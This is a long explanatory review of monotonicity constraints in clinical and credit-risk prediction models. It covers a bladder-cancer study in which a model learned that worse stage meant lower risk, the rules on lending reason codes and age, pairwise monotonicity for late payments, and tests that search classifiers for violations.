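Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, systematically searched for reversals of this kind. They used data from BOXIT, a 51-site British trial of patients whose bladder cancer had not grown into the muscle. These tumors often return after surgeons remove them, so patients need regular cystoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bladder with a camera. A Ta tumor is confined to the bladder's inner lining, and a T1 tumor has grown into the tissue beneath. Carcinoma in situ is a flat, aggressive growth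 within the lining. European guidelines associate T1 tumors and carcinoma in situ with a higher risk of recurrence than Ta tumors.

The trial enrolled 472 patients between 2007 and 2012. Abbas and colleagues left out 37 who had no recurrence but less than two years of follow-up. Of the remaining 435, 153 (35.2 percent) had a recurrence. The team trained XGBoost on 18 inputs, with and without constraints on seven of them, and took the direction of each constraint from published European risk tables. They removed combined scores that re-encode stage or carcinoma in situ, because the model could have used them to bypass the constraints. They trained and tested each version 50 times, by dividing the patients into five parts in ten ways and holding out each part in turn.

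Abbas and colleagues' basic check for violations is a counterfactual direction test. It changes one constrained feature to the next-worse value in the cohort, such as from Ta to T1, and counts a violation if the predicted risk falls. They applied the test to each feature in all 50 folds. For comparison, they computed the rank correlation between each feature's value and its SHAP contribution. The correlation is positive if, according to SHAP, higher values mostly raise the predicted risk.

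| Feature | Tests in which risk fell, without constraints | Largest fall (percentage points) | SHAP correlation without constraints | SHAP correlation with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 | −0.66 | +0.67 |
| Tumor stage | 74.3% | 21.8 | −0.85 | +0.88 |
| Tumor grade | 74.3% | 17.5 | −0.78 | +0.91 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 | +0.34 | +0.91 |
| Tumor diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 | +0.87 | +0.92 |
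| Number of tumors | 19.7% | 11.9 | +0.84 | +0.87 |
| Recurrence rate before the trial | 7.6% | 10.8 | +0.78 | +0.79 |

Without constraints, the average violation rate over the seven features was 47.5 percent, ranging from 40.1 to 53.6 percent across the folds. The constraints make violations impossible, so the rate with them was zero.

The violation rates for different features are hard to compare because the steps differ in size. Going from Ta to T1 is a large clinical change, but the next age in the cohort may be only a year higher. Some of the tested records are also contradictory. Abbas and colleagues rank Tis, the code for carcinoma in situ as the main tumor, above T1, so a patient can move from T1 to Tis while a separate input still records no carcinoma in situ. Such cases may account for some of the stage violations, but not for those between Ta and T1.

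### Reversed associations and overfitting

For stage, the model had learned a pattern that was in the records. The cancer returned in 45.1 percent of the 204 patients at stage Ta, 28.4 percent of the 183 at T1 and 18.8 percent of the 48 at Tis. Carcinoma in situ doesn't explain the gap between Ta and T1, because among patients without it the rates were 47.4 and 28.3 percent.

The number of tumors is the more important test because patients in this cohort with more tumors did have more recurrences, as the guidelines predict. The unconstrained model still lowered the predicted risk in 19.7 percent of the tests that raised the number of tumors, once by 11.9 percentage points. These decreases can't be explained as a faithful fit to an unusual cohort. Overfitting is the most likely explanation, although the raw association does not settle what happens with all other inputs fixed. By a standard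 sample-size formula, a model with 18 inputs would need 1,454 patients, and 435 patients support only about five inputs.

Logistic regression helps to separate the two sources of violations. It computes

log-odds of recurrence = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₈x₁₈,

so raising the input xₖ by d changes the log-odds by bₖd for every patient. If bₖ has the wrong sign, every test of that feature is a violation, and if it has the right sign, none is. The weight for carcinoma in situ was negative in all 50 folds, the weight for grade in 47 and the weight for stage in 41. The average violation rate was 41.1 percent, not much below that of XGBoost.

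But logistic regression's wrong signs were almost all on carcinoma in situ, grade and stage. With seven features and 50 folds, the model had 350 weights, of which 41.1 percent, or about 144, had the wrong sign. Those three features account for 138 of them, which leaves about six among the 200 weights for the other four features, or 3 percent. XGBoost's average violation rate on those four was 23.5 percent. So logistic regression mostly reproduced the reversed associations in the cohort, while XGBoost added violations on features that the simpler model usually got right. Choosing the simpler model would therefore have prevented most of the violations caused by overfitting but none of those caused by the treatment paradox, if that is what reversed the associations.

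### Why AUC, calibration and importance plots did not reveal it

The mean AUC was 0.718 without constraints and 0.723 with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.47). The test patients came from the same trial as the training patients, and in both groups higher stage went with fewer recurrences. A model that learned this reversed association therefore ranked the test patients no worse, so AUC didn't reveal the problem. When the models were tested on hospitals left out of training, the pooled AUC was 0.721 for both versions, which is unsurprising if the association is reversed across the trial's hospitals.

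Calibration compares predicted risks with observed frequencies. Before any correction, the unconstrained model predicted too many recurrences, with 80 observed for every 100 expected. Abbas and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, which passes each prediction through an S-shaped curve fitted to the outcomes. This brought the calibration slope to its ideal value of 1.00, but all the violations remained because the curve always rises. If the model gives a T1 patient a lower score than an otherwise identical Ta patient, the rescaled score is also lower. Checking calibration separately for each stage would probably not have exposed the problem, since T1 patients in this trial did have fewer recurrences.

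SHAP's failure to expose the reversal came more from how people normally read its results than from the method itself. The usual importance plot ranks inputs by the average size of their contributions and ignores the sign. The common "beeswarm" plot does show direction, but Abbas and colleagues displayed only the ten most important inputs, which did not include stage or carcinoma in situ. Anyone who checked the signed contributions for stage would have seen the reversal immediately, since their correlation with stage was −0.85.

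Even the signed correlations are a poor substitute for the direction test, because a model can follow the right overall trend across patients while making many local mistakes. The number of tumors had a correlation of +0.84 but failed almost a fifth of its tests. The correlation for age was still positive, although 40 percent of its tests were violations.

### Should a constraint overrule the records?

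The constraint on stage rules out a pattern in the data. The difference between Ta and T1 was statistically significant, and Abbas and colleagues report that T1 patients also had fewer recurrences than Ta patients in PHOTO, another British trial. On this view, the unconstrained model was right about these patients and the constraint made it less accurate for them. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) argue more generally in *Precision psychiatry* that a clinical model is meant to predict the outcome from the patient's characteristics, whether or not these cause it, and that it is an overstatement to call all non-causal models futile or harmful.

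The answer depends on what the prediction is for. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes several risks a model might predict. One is the risk under the care patients usually receive, including any treatment they start later. This prediction remains valid for new patients only if doctors treat them much as they treated the patients in the data. Another is the risk if the patient never receives the treatment. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs this second risk, and predictions of it stay valid when treatment policy changes.

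A hospital that wants to forecast next year's recurrences, with no change in treatment, needs the risk under usual care, and the direction the unconstrained model learned for stage may work well for that. The same prediction is dangerous for a doctor who wants to find patients who can safely have less treatment, because that doctor needs the risk without treatment. *From algorithms to action* (2024) argues that models of this kind depend on the assumption that doctors will keep making the decisions they always made, so a model's accuracy does not establish its value for making new ones. Abbas and colleagues defend the constraint on similar grounds, arguing that an association produced by treatment may vanish in a clinic that assigns treatment differently.

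But a constraint does not turn risk under usual care into untreated risk. In the example, the observed rates under usual care were 23 percent for severe patients and 28.2 percent for mild ones. If the two groups are equally large, requiring that severe patients never get the lower prediction would pool these rates and give everyone 25.6 percent. This is an improvement, because a doctor would no longer see severe patients as safer than mild ones. However, the prediction for severe patients would still be only about half their untreated risk of 50 percent, and the predictions would fit usual care slightly worse than before.

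Estimating the untreated risk requires different methods and, according to van Geloven and colleagues, data on whatever influenced both the treatment decisions and the outcome. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*, for example, aims to estimate this risk directly. BOXIT was a randomized trial, but it did not randomize how intensively patients were treated relative to the severity of their disease, so its randomization does not remove the need for these methods and data.

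It is also uncertain whether treatment caused the reversal. Abbas and colleagues consider it the more likely explanation but say they couldn't test it directly, because the trial has no measure of treatment intensity that is independent enough of severity. They rule out selection bias because the reversal is present among all 472 enrolled patients, but this only shows that their own exclusion of 37 patients didn't cause it. The trial's entry criteria could still have contributed, because it admitted only people at intermediate or high risk. A T1 tumor could be enough to put someone in that group, while a patient with a Ta tumor might need other warning signs, such as several tumors or earlier recurrences. Ta patients in the trial may therefore have been unusually prone to recurrence. The model includes some of these warning signs, which should weaken the effect, but it can't account for any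 that the trial didn't record.

A constraint can guard against a harmful misreading of a reversed association even when no one knows why it is reversed. A model of covid-19 deaths, based on the records of over 17 million British adults, gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers. Van Geloven and colleagues think a likely reason is that the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, and so attributed part of smoking's harm to the disease. The model's developers warned against a causal reading, but policymakers in France still nearly excluded smokers from protective measures.

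The direction given in the guidelines could also be wrong. Abbas and colleagues cite an earlier study of bladder cancer patients on long-term treatment with BCG, a bacterial preparation that stimulates the immune system. In that study, the number of tumors and the prior recurrence rate predicted recurrence, while stage and grade predicted progression and death. If the same holds for most patients today, stage may have little effect on recurrence, and requiring that a higher stage never lower the predicted risk is much better justified in a model of progression than in one of recurrence.

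### A silenced feature and an uncertain cost

The constrained model almost stopped using stage instead of learning that higher stage raises the risk of recurrence. This happens when the data never support the direction a constraint permits. Among the 18 inputs, the median importance rank was 17 for stage, 15 for grade and 18 for carcinoma in situ. The SHAP correlations for these features changed from strongly negative to strongly positive, but a correlation does not measure the size of the contributions, which were close to zero. Telling a clinician only that the model now "responds correctly" to carcinoma in situ would therefore be misleading about how it works.

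Abbas and colleagues regard this as correct behavior, since a model with no effect of stage is safer than one with a reversed effect. That is reasonable when the alternative is to recommend less treatment for worse disease. But users should know that a model whose predictions barely change with stage won't show a doctor that an untreated T1 tumor is more dangerous.

These features had little influence on the model's predictions, which also helps to explain why AUC did not fall. Prior recurrence rate, age, number of tumors and tumor diameter were four of the five most important features, and the model relied little on the others. When Abbas and colleagues retrained it on only five inputs, the AUC was 0.727.

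They say the constraints did not reduce performance, but the trial was too small to show this. With 153 recurrences among 435 patients, an AUC of about 0.72 has a standard error of roughly 0.027. Testing both versions on the same patients gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. If the errors in the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 0.012, so a true loss of 0.015 would be compatible with the observed gain of 0.005. A loss of 1.1 percent, the average that Koklev found on the Taiwanese credit data, would be only 0.008 here and could easily have gone unnoticed.

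The constrained model did much better than the older European risk tables, which had an AUC of 0.628. Abbas and colleagues calculate that if doctors acted on predicted risks of 30 percent or more, using the model would avoid seven more cystoscopies per 100 patients than using the tables. But these comparisons are between a newly trained model and an old scoring system, so they don't measure the benefit of the constraints. Abbas and colleagues call for independent external validation before clinical use. No patient's care depended on the model, so showing that it benefits patients would require studying what happens when doctors use its predictions.

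### Other clinical models from 2025 and 2026

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found violations that probably had a different cause. The researchers predicted whether 85,432 prostate cancer patients would be alive ten years after treatment. They surveyed five clinicians about the direction of each input's effect and, after further discussion with one clinical collaborator, constrained nine inputs. An unconstrained XGBoost model trained on 68,345 patients had irregular curves for tumor stage, for PSA (a blood marker) and for one measure of how abnormal the cancer cells look. Some irregularities occurred at values common in the data. The AUC was 0.77 with and without constraints.

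The curves that Vallon and colleagues describe rise and fall irregularly rather than reversing the whole trend, although Abbas and colleagues cite the study as another model that learned that worse stage means better survival. Vallon and colleagues point to noise and to "underspecification", where the same training procedure can produce many models that are equally accurate but behave differently. They set an input to the same value for every test patient, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each other value. Averaging can miss violations that cancel out across patients, so their method is less sensitive than the direction test.

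Vallon and colleagues also trained each version on 300 random samples at each of many sizes between 100 and 8,000 patients. The constraints improved AUC at sizes of 100 and 200 and made no visible difference above that. Constraints imposed in the wrong direction worsened performance. This is stronger evidence than the bladder cancer study that constraints do little harm to performance, but it comes from a case where the data broadly match what clinicians believe.

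In another experiment, six clinicians compared SHAP plots from constrained and unconstrained models for 216 patients, without knowing how the models differed. The more the two explanations differed, the more often the clinicians chose the constrained model. Each additional unit of difference multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.34 (p = 0.031). This suggests experts can notice some problems in individual predictions, mainly when the problems are large. Only one clinician reviewed each patient's plots, so the experiment could not measure how much clinicians agree with each other.

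Some developers now impose constraints from the start. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026) describes a model that predicts kidney injury in intensive care and is constrained so that higher creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, cannot lower the predicted risk. One stated aim is to prevent reversals caused by noise or missing data.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Blood Transfusion Need and Dose*, used constraints in a model for patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract. The model reached an AUC of 0.971 at a hospital left out of training, against 0.920 for ordinary XGBoost. But they also limited which inputs could interact and weighted patient groups differently, so the gain can't be credited to the constraints. The treatment paradox is less of a threat here because the outcome is itself a treatment decision. Doctors give blood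 when hemoglobin is low, so the records link low hemoglobin to transfusion.

Dueñas-Ruiz, Manzano Nieves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score*, used data from 14,848 intensive care admissions to update a points score that predicts death. The original score adds points as each organ's condition worsens, and the researchers required the new score to do the same. The new score's AUC was 0.811, compared with 0.751 for a version of the old score and 0.818 for unconstrained XGBoost. The 0.007 gap between the new score and XGBoost cannot be attributed to monotonicity alone, because the new score also has to use whole numbers and add up its inputs without interactions.

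Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues left blood pressure unconstrained. Their database stores each patient's most abnormal reading, which may be dangerously low or dangerously high, so neither an increasing nor a decreasing constraint would be right. They did require that being on a ventilator or on drugs that support blood pressure never lower a patient's points. This makes sense for predicting deaths, since patients who receive such support are usually sicker. But the same rule would badly mislead a doctor deciding whether to start a ventilator, because the treatment could never appear to help.

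## Consumer lending: reasons for refusal, and which borrowers a constraint affects

A refused loan applicant usually sees only a short list of reasons and has to guess from it what to change. US lenders have had to give such reasons for decades, which gave them an early practical motive to use monotone models. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) describes how lenders long relied on logistic regression because it met regulators' demands for transparency, explainability and fairness. Logistic regression gives each input a single weight, whose sign shows whether the input raises or lowers the score. Boosted trees and neural networks often predict better but lack this property, and monotonicity constraints restore it.

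*Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, a 2021 conference abstract by McBurnett, Sembolini and colleagues, makes this argument. It compares explanations from constrained and unconstrained models, both neural networks and XGBoost, and reports that the unconstrained models gave consumers "nonsensical explanations" in all four cases examined, while the constrained models gave advice people could act on. All six authors worked at Equifax, a credit bureau that sells credit scores, and the abstract contains no figures. It shows what part of the industry believed at the time but is not evidence of how often unconstrained models mislead people.

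### A true reason that leads to bad advice

Suppose a lender's model adds up points for each input, and more points mean lower risk. One input is card utilization, the share of an applicant's credit card limits that is already borrowed. The unconstrained model gives 55 points for utilization below 40 percent, 34 points between 40 and 80 percent, and 40 points above 80 percent. The rise from 34 to 40 points is a chance pattern in a few records. An applicant at 85 percent gets 40 points for utilization and 610 in total, but the lender requires 620.

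The lender can choose the reasons for the refusal by comparing the applicant's points on each input with the average among people who only just passed. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on refusal notices, suggests this method among others. Suppose people who only just passed average 52 points for utilization, 12 more than the applicant, and the applicant's shortfall is smaller on every other input. The notice says that card utilization is too high. The applicant pays down the cards to 60 percent, applies again, and now gets 34 points for utilization instead of 40, and 604 in total.

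The notice was accurate. The applicant had lost the most points on utilization, and getting it below 40 percent would have raised the total to 625. But the applicant had no way of knowing that a partial repayment would lower the total.

A monotonicity constraint prevents this loss. If the two upper bands hold equally many borrowers, isotonic pooling gives both 37 points. The applicant then starts at 607, stays there after paying down to 60 percent, and reaches 625 below 40 percent. The constraint doesn't guarantee a gain, so the applicant repays a lot of debt to get to 60 percent without gaining any points. Real constrained models also have such flat stretches. In Chen and Ye's model of the Taiwanese credit card data, for example, the output barely changes for delays beyond two months.

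Models with interactions have no fixed number of points per input, so a lender might use SHAP to find the reasons for a refusal. SHAP measures how the prediction changes when the applicant's own utilization replaces reference values, and averages this change over many combinations of the other inputs. In a constrained model with fixed reference values, raising utilization while the other inputs stay the same can move each of these predictions only in the agreed direction, so their average can only move that way too. Higher utilization therefore never improves the SHAP contribution for utilization.

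### What the law requires

The main US rules on refusals are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). A lender's statement of reasons must be specific and give the principal ones. Under the regulation's text, as reproduced by BankersOnline, a lender can't just say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". Under the CFPB's commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe factors the lender actually scored.

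The commentary does not, however, prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons or a fixed number of them, though it says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the period was too short. The lender must disclose a true reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

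A strange reason for refusal is therefore acceptable if it is the real one, and the utilization notice in the example appears to comply. Most applicants will assume that the factor named in a notice affects the decision in the obvious direction. A monotonicity constraint makes that assumption correct, at least when nothing else changes.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit score to list up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. This list doesn't replace the reasons that ECOA requires, and neither law guarantees that acting on a reason will improve a person's score.

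In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular about refusals based on complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons still applies because it comes from the regulation itself.

Regulation B comes closest to a shape constraint in its treatment of age. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a statistically sound scoring system may use age, but it may not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant (62 or older). If the system gives points by age group, elderly applicants must get at least as many points as the most favored younger group.

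This rule restricts how age groups are ordered but doesn't require monotonicity. Suppose a lender gives 10 points to people under 30, 25 to those aged 30 to 44, 20 to those aged 45 to 61, and 25 to everyone older. The points fall at age 45, but the scheme satisfies the rule because no younger group gets more than the oldest group's 25. A score that never falls with age would always satisfy the rule, so a monotonicity constraint on age is one way to comply, though it is stricter than necessary.

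The age rule is still in the text after a major revision of Regulation B in 2026. As the summary of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* explains, the revision concerns three other matters:

- disparate impact, which is liability for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group
- statements that discourage people from applying
- special credit programs for disadvantaged groups

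Two lawsuits challenge these changes. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that fair housing groups and two companies filed the first in Washington on May 27, 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the second followed in Massachusetts on October 29.

US banks also receive supervisory guidance on managing the risks of their models, and regulators replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes a check of "conceptual soundness", in which reviewers examine a model's design, assumptions and data. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, it mentions interpretability measures as a more practical alternative. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory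 criticism solely for departing from it.

Chen and Ye wrote in 2022 that regulators would be unlikely to accept a model that broke monotonicity, even if it was very accurate. That may have been what supervisors expected then, but *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance from the OCC, which regulates national banks, does not require monotonicity. It also withdraws a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

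The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk. The leasing federation Leaseurope notes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, documentation, human oversight and suitable accuracy. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

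Monotonicity does not appear in any of these US or EU rules. A lender can constrain its model as one way to meet the rules' broader duties, and the lender decides which inputs to constrain and in which direction.

### When one late payment should outweigh another

Ordinary monotonicity can't prevent every perverse incentive, even in a model that adds up one curve per input. Many credit files count late payments separately by length of delay. Suppose a borrower with no late payments has a predicted default risk of 7.6 percent, or log-odds of −2.5. One payment 30 to 59 days late adds 0.9 to the log-odds, which raises the risk to 16.8 percent. One payment 90 or more days late adds only 0.6, which raises it to 13.0 percent.

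Suppose a model's predicted risk rises with a borrower's counts of 30-day and 90-day delinquencies, but a 30-day delinquency adds more risk than a 90-day one. The model passes a monotonicity test on each count, yet a borrower who is 45 days behind would look safer after leaving the bill unpaid until day 90. The usual test misses this because it changes one count and holds the other fixed. When a bill passes from one category to the other, the 30-day count falls by one and the 90-day count rises by one.

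Chen and Ye address this with pairwise monotonicity, which compares the weights of two inputs. Let r(a, b, x) be the predicted risk of someone with a payments at least 90 days late, b payments 30 to 59 days late, and other inputs x. The constraint is

r(k, k + c, x) ≤ r(k + c, k, x) for every count k, every c > 0 and every x.

When a borrower has equal counts of long and short delays, adding c long delays must raise the risk at least as much as adding c short ones. In an additive model, each step on the 90-day curve must therefore be at least as large as the same-numbered step on the 30-day curve. The example breaks the constraint at the first step, which is 0.6 on the 90-day curve and 0.9 on the 30-day curve.

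Chen and Ye found a very similar violation in a real data set. They used Give Me Some Credit, a public competition data set, which had 120,969 borrowers after they removed incomplete records. About 7 percent of these borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind on a debt. They trained a GAM whose curves are small neural networks. Without constraints, the model gave more weight to payments 30 to 59 days late than to payments 60 to 89 days late. Testing each input separately would not have revealed this, because all three late-payment curves rose as they should.

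To enforce both kinds of monotonicity, Chen and Ye added penalties to the training objective and increased them until no violations remained at the points they checked. These checks are computationally feasible in an additive model because each involves only one or two curves rather than every combination of inputs. The AUC was 0.800 with and without constraints, compared with 0.779 for logistic regression. The comparison used one split of the data, and Chen and Ye don't report how often retraining would produce the same violation.

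Late-payment records may themselves be misleading. Collection agencies press hard for the most overdue debts, which may get some of them repaid. People with the worst histories also seldom get credit, so few of them appear in the data. The first explanation resembles the treatment paradox in medicine, with debt collection in the role of treatment, but the data sets don't record what the collectors did.

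Chance alone can also reverse the order of two weights. Chen and Zhang extended their simulation to two counts, one with 1.2 times the effect of the other. The averages broke ordinary monotonicity for the count with the larger effect in 5.4 percent of runs and for the other in 21.6 percent, and they broke pairwise monotonicity in 69.2 percent.

The arithmetic shows why the pairwise order is so fragile. In the simulation, going from three events to four raises the outcome by

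- 1.2 × ln(14/13) ≈ 0.089 for the heavier count
- ln(14/13) ≈ 0.074 for the lighter count

The difference is only 0.015. A typical run has about 16 records with four events of the heavier kind and 7 with four of the lighter kind, so the standard errors of the two averages are roughly 0.05 and 0.08, several times larger than the difference between them.

Chen and Zhang also found violations in a FICO data set of applications for home equity credit lines. Their unconstrained model broke both kinds of monotonicity for recent delinquencies. AUC was 0.800 without constraints and 0.801 with them.

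Pairwise monotonicity also has a gap, because it compares the effects of one more delinquency of each type only when the counts of both types are equal. Suppose the first four 90-day delinquencies add 1.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the log-odds, and the first four 30-day delinquencies add 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Each 90-day delinquency adds at least as much as the corresponding 30-day one, so the model satisfies the constraint.

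Suppose a borrower has three 90-day delinquencies and another bill that is 45 days late. Together these add 2.3 + 0.5 = 2.8. If the borrower lets the bill run to 90 days, it becomes a fourth 90-day delinquency and the total falls to 2.4, so waiting still improves the borrower's score.

Chen and Ye justify the equal-counts condition by arguing that, with diminishing effects, five recent credit inquiries and no older ones aren't obviously worse than two recent and three older ones. That seems right for inquiries, but the case for comparing unequal counts is much stronger when a single bill moves from one category to the other. In their conclusion, they suggest that late payments may need a stricter rule, under which a longer delay always counts for more.

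In an additive model, such a rule would require the smallest step on the 90-day curve to be at least as large as the largest step on the 30-day curve. The fourth long delay in the example would have to add at least 0.5 instead of 0.1. This would close the gap, but the model could no longer represent a fading effect of repeated long delays, even if the effect really does fade.

### Who gains and who loses when a lender constrains its model

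Constraints also change the scores of people who never try to improve theirs. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) studied which borrowers this affects. The researchers, from Spain's central bank and two universities in Madrid, trained XGBoost with and without constraints on data from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lending platform. They based the direction of most constraints on widely accepted relationships or basic financial theory. One constrained input was the FICO score, a common US credit score, to which the unconstrained model had responded unevenly.

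The constrained model was slightly less accurate. *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, by two members of the team, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, reports a difference in the second decimal but does not name the measure. If the measure is AUC, that could be a fall from 0.70 to 0.69, which might well matter to a large lender. Koklev's comparison across five credit data sets is better evidence of the average loss of accuracy.

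The constraints pulled predictions toward the average, lowering high predicted risks and raising low ones. One likely reason is that unconstrained trees can pick out small groups of borrowers with unusually high or low risk, even when this reverses the expected relationship between an input and risk. The constraints move predictions for some of these groups closer to those for similar borrowers. This should improve predictions for new borrowers where the unusual risk came from overfitting. Accuracy fell a little, so some of the differences were probably real.

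Predicted risk also fell more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid, and the researchers think this explains the lower accuracy. But a pull toward the average can produce this pattern without making the model worse at ranking borrowers. Suppose 20 percent of borrowers default, and the average predicted risk is 32 percent for them, 17 percent for the rest, and 20 percent overall. If every prediction moves a tenth of the way toward 20 percent, the defaulters' average falls by 1.2 points to 30.8 percent, and the others' average rises by 0.3 points to 17.3 percent. AUC is unchanged because the borrowers stay in the same order, and it can fall only if some defaulters drop below people who repaid.

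Whether a borrower gains or loses a loan depends on the lender's cutoff. With the same pull toward 20 percent:

| Lender refuses above | Risk without constraints | Risk with constraints | Effect on this borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 10.55% | loses the loan |
| 30% | 31% | 29.9% | gains the loan |

A cautious lender would refuse some people it used to accept, and a lenient lender would accept some it used to refuse. If the pull were even, adjusting the cutoff would restore every decision. The pull was uneven on the Lending Club data, so some borrowers' ranking relative to others probably changed, and no single cutoff could undo that.

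Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. That may be true of the total number of loans, but borrowers whose predicted risk rises could still find it harder to get one. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso write that the low-risk borrowers whose predicted risk rose were often younger people with higher incomes. They give no figures for these groups, so the shift could be trivial or serious.

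In the US, a shift that disadvantaged younger borrowers on average might once have led to a disparate-impact claim, since ECOA covers age. Under the 2026 version of Regulation B, such claims fail unless the lender intended the disadvantage, and the special rule on points for age protects only people aged 62 and over. A lender that wants to know whom its constraints affect will have to compare predictions itself, with and without the constraints, for each group of borrowers. The study suggests that a list of important inputs won't show who is affected, because both models relied mainly on the same inputs, including loan term, installment size, income and FICO score.

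### When following the advice changes several inputs

McBurnett and colleagues claimed that constrained models give consumers information they can use to improve their scores. The claim holds if a consumer can change one constrained input without changing any others, but many real actions change several inputs at once.

Suppose a notice gives "number of open accounts" as a reason, and the applicant responds by closing an unused credit card. The unused card has a limit of $4,000, and the applicant's other card has a limit of $6,000 and a balance of $3,000. Closing the unused card removes its limit from the total, so utilization rises from 3,000/10,000 = 30 percent to 3,000/6,000 = 50 percent.

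The constrained model from the earlier example gives 55 points for utilization of 30 percent and 37 points for 50 percent. If having one account fewer adds 5 points, closing the card still lowers the applicant's total by 13. This violates no constraint, because the constraints only require that the score not fall when one input improves and the other stays the same. Closing the card reduces the number of accounts but also raises utilization.

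Give Me Some Credit contains both of these inputs. The FICO home equity data have others that could also change, such as the percentage of accounts with a balance. If three of six accounts have balances and the borrower closes one of the other three, that percentage rises from 50 to 60, provided the credit bureau doesn't count the closed account.

Group monotonicity guarantees the result of an action only if every input the action changes is constrained and moves in the favorable direction. If any input is unconstrained or moves the wrong way, the total effect depends on the sizes of the separate effects, which monotonicity does not restrict.

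Advice to lower card utilization may be safe or unsafe, depending on how the applicant follows it. Repaying the cards from savings lowers utilization and perhaps the number of cards with balances, so a model with monotonicity constraints on both can't lower the applicant's score for it. If the lender also counts savings, though, that input gets worse. Repaying the cards with a new loan also lowers utilization, but it adds an account, an installment debt and probably a credit inquiry. Asking for a higher card limit may also add an inquiry.

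Developers could write constraints for particular borrower actions. Pairwise monotonicity already does something like this for a bill that gets older, because it compares two inputs that change together. A rule that closing an unused card must never lower the score would need to cover simultaneous changes in the number of accounts, the utilization ratio and any other affected input. It might also be a bad rule, because people with little unused credit may be more likely to default.

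More practically, the lender can work out what the applicant's complete record would be after a proposed action and run the model on it before recommending anything. For the card closure, this would show the loss of 13 points. The forecast could still be wrong if the applicant's income or other debts change before the next application, or if the lender retrains the model or raises the cutoff. A monotonicity constraint applies only to records scored by the same model, so even an applicant who improves every constrained input can get a lower score from next year's version.

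## Ninety standard classifiers searched for violations

Studies of a single cancer or credit model can't show how common monotonicity violations are, partly because models with violations are more likely to end up in papers. Sharma and Wehrheim made an early broad count in 2020. They trained nine standard algorithms on each of ten public data sets and searched all 90 models for violations. Eight were unconstrained algorithms from scikit-learn, and the ninth was LightGBM with monotonicity constraints.

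The data sets had between 205 and 32,561 rows. In each, the researchers chose two to ten features that they thought should be monotone. They tested weak group monotonicity, which allows several of these features to rise together while everything else stays fixed. Every model predicted a class from an ordered list, such as "no", "medium" and "high", rather than a probability.

### Computing a violation instead of guessing one

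Random tests can easily miss violations that occupy a small part of the feature space. Sharma and Wehrheim's method, verification-based testing, calculates where a violation is likely to be. It needs only the model's predictions, so it works for any algorithm:

1. Run the model on many inputs, mostly random ones, and train a decision tree to imitate its predictions.
2. Translate the tree into logical statements.
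3. Have a solver look for a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity in the tree.
4. Run the real model on this pair. If its predictions are also in the wrong order, the search is over.
5. If they are not, add the model's predictions for the pair to the tree's training data, retrain the tree and go back to step 2.

In the loan example described earlier, the tree makes these decisions (income is in thousands of dollars):

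| Contract length | Income below 30 | Income from 30 to below 50 | Income of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | no | high | high |
| 10 or more | medium | medium | high |

Each route through the tree becomes an if-then statement, such as "if the contract is below 10 and the income is at least 30, the loan is high". The program writes out these statements twice, once for each of two applicants, and adds three conditions:

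contract₁ ≤ contract₂, income₁ = income₂, loan₁ > loan₂.

The solver either finds values that satisfy all the conditions or proves that none exist. Here it finds the violation already mentioned, in which the loan falls from high to medium at an income of 30 when the contract length rises from 9 to 10. The same reversal occurs at every income in the middle column.

Retraining the tree is slow, so the program first collects several candidate pairs from the same tree. If it forbids a contract length of 9, the solver returns 8, and if it then forbids 8, the solver returns 7. It can also negate one of the tests on an applicant's path through the tree, which makes the solver search a different part of it.

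The researchers compared this method with adaptive random testing and property-based testing. Adaptive random testing draws pairs at random but favors those farthest from the pairs already tried. For property-based testing, they used Hypothesis, a general tool that generates test inputs for Python programs. All three methods had a limit of about 1,000 pairs per model.

### Violations in at least 75 of 80 unconstrained models

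The table shows in how many of the ten models per algorithm each method found a violation.

| Algorithm | Verification-based testing | Adaptive random testing | Property-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 9 | 9 | 7 |
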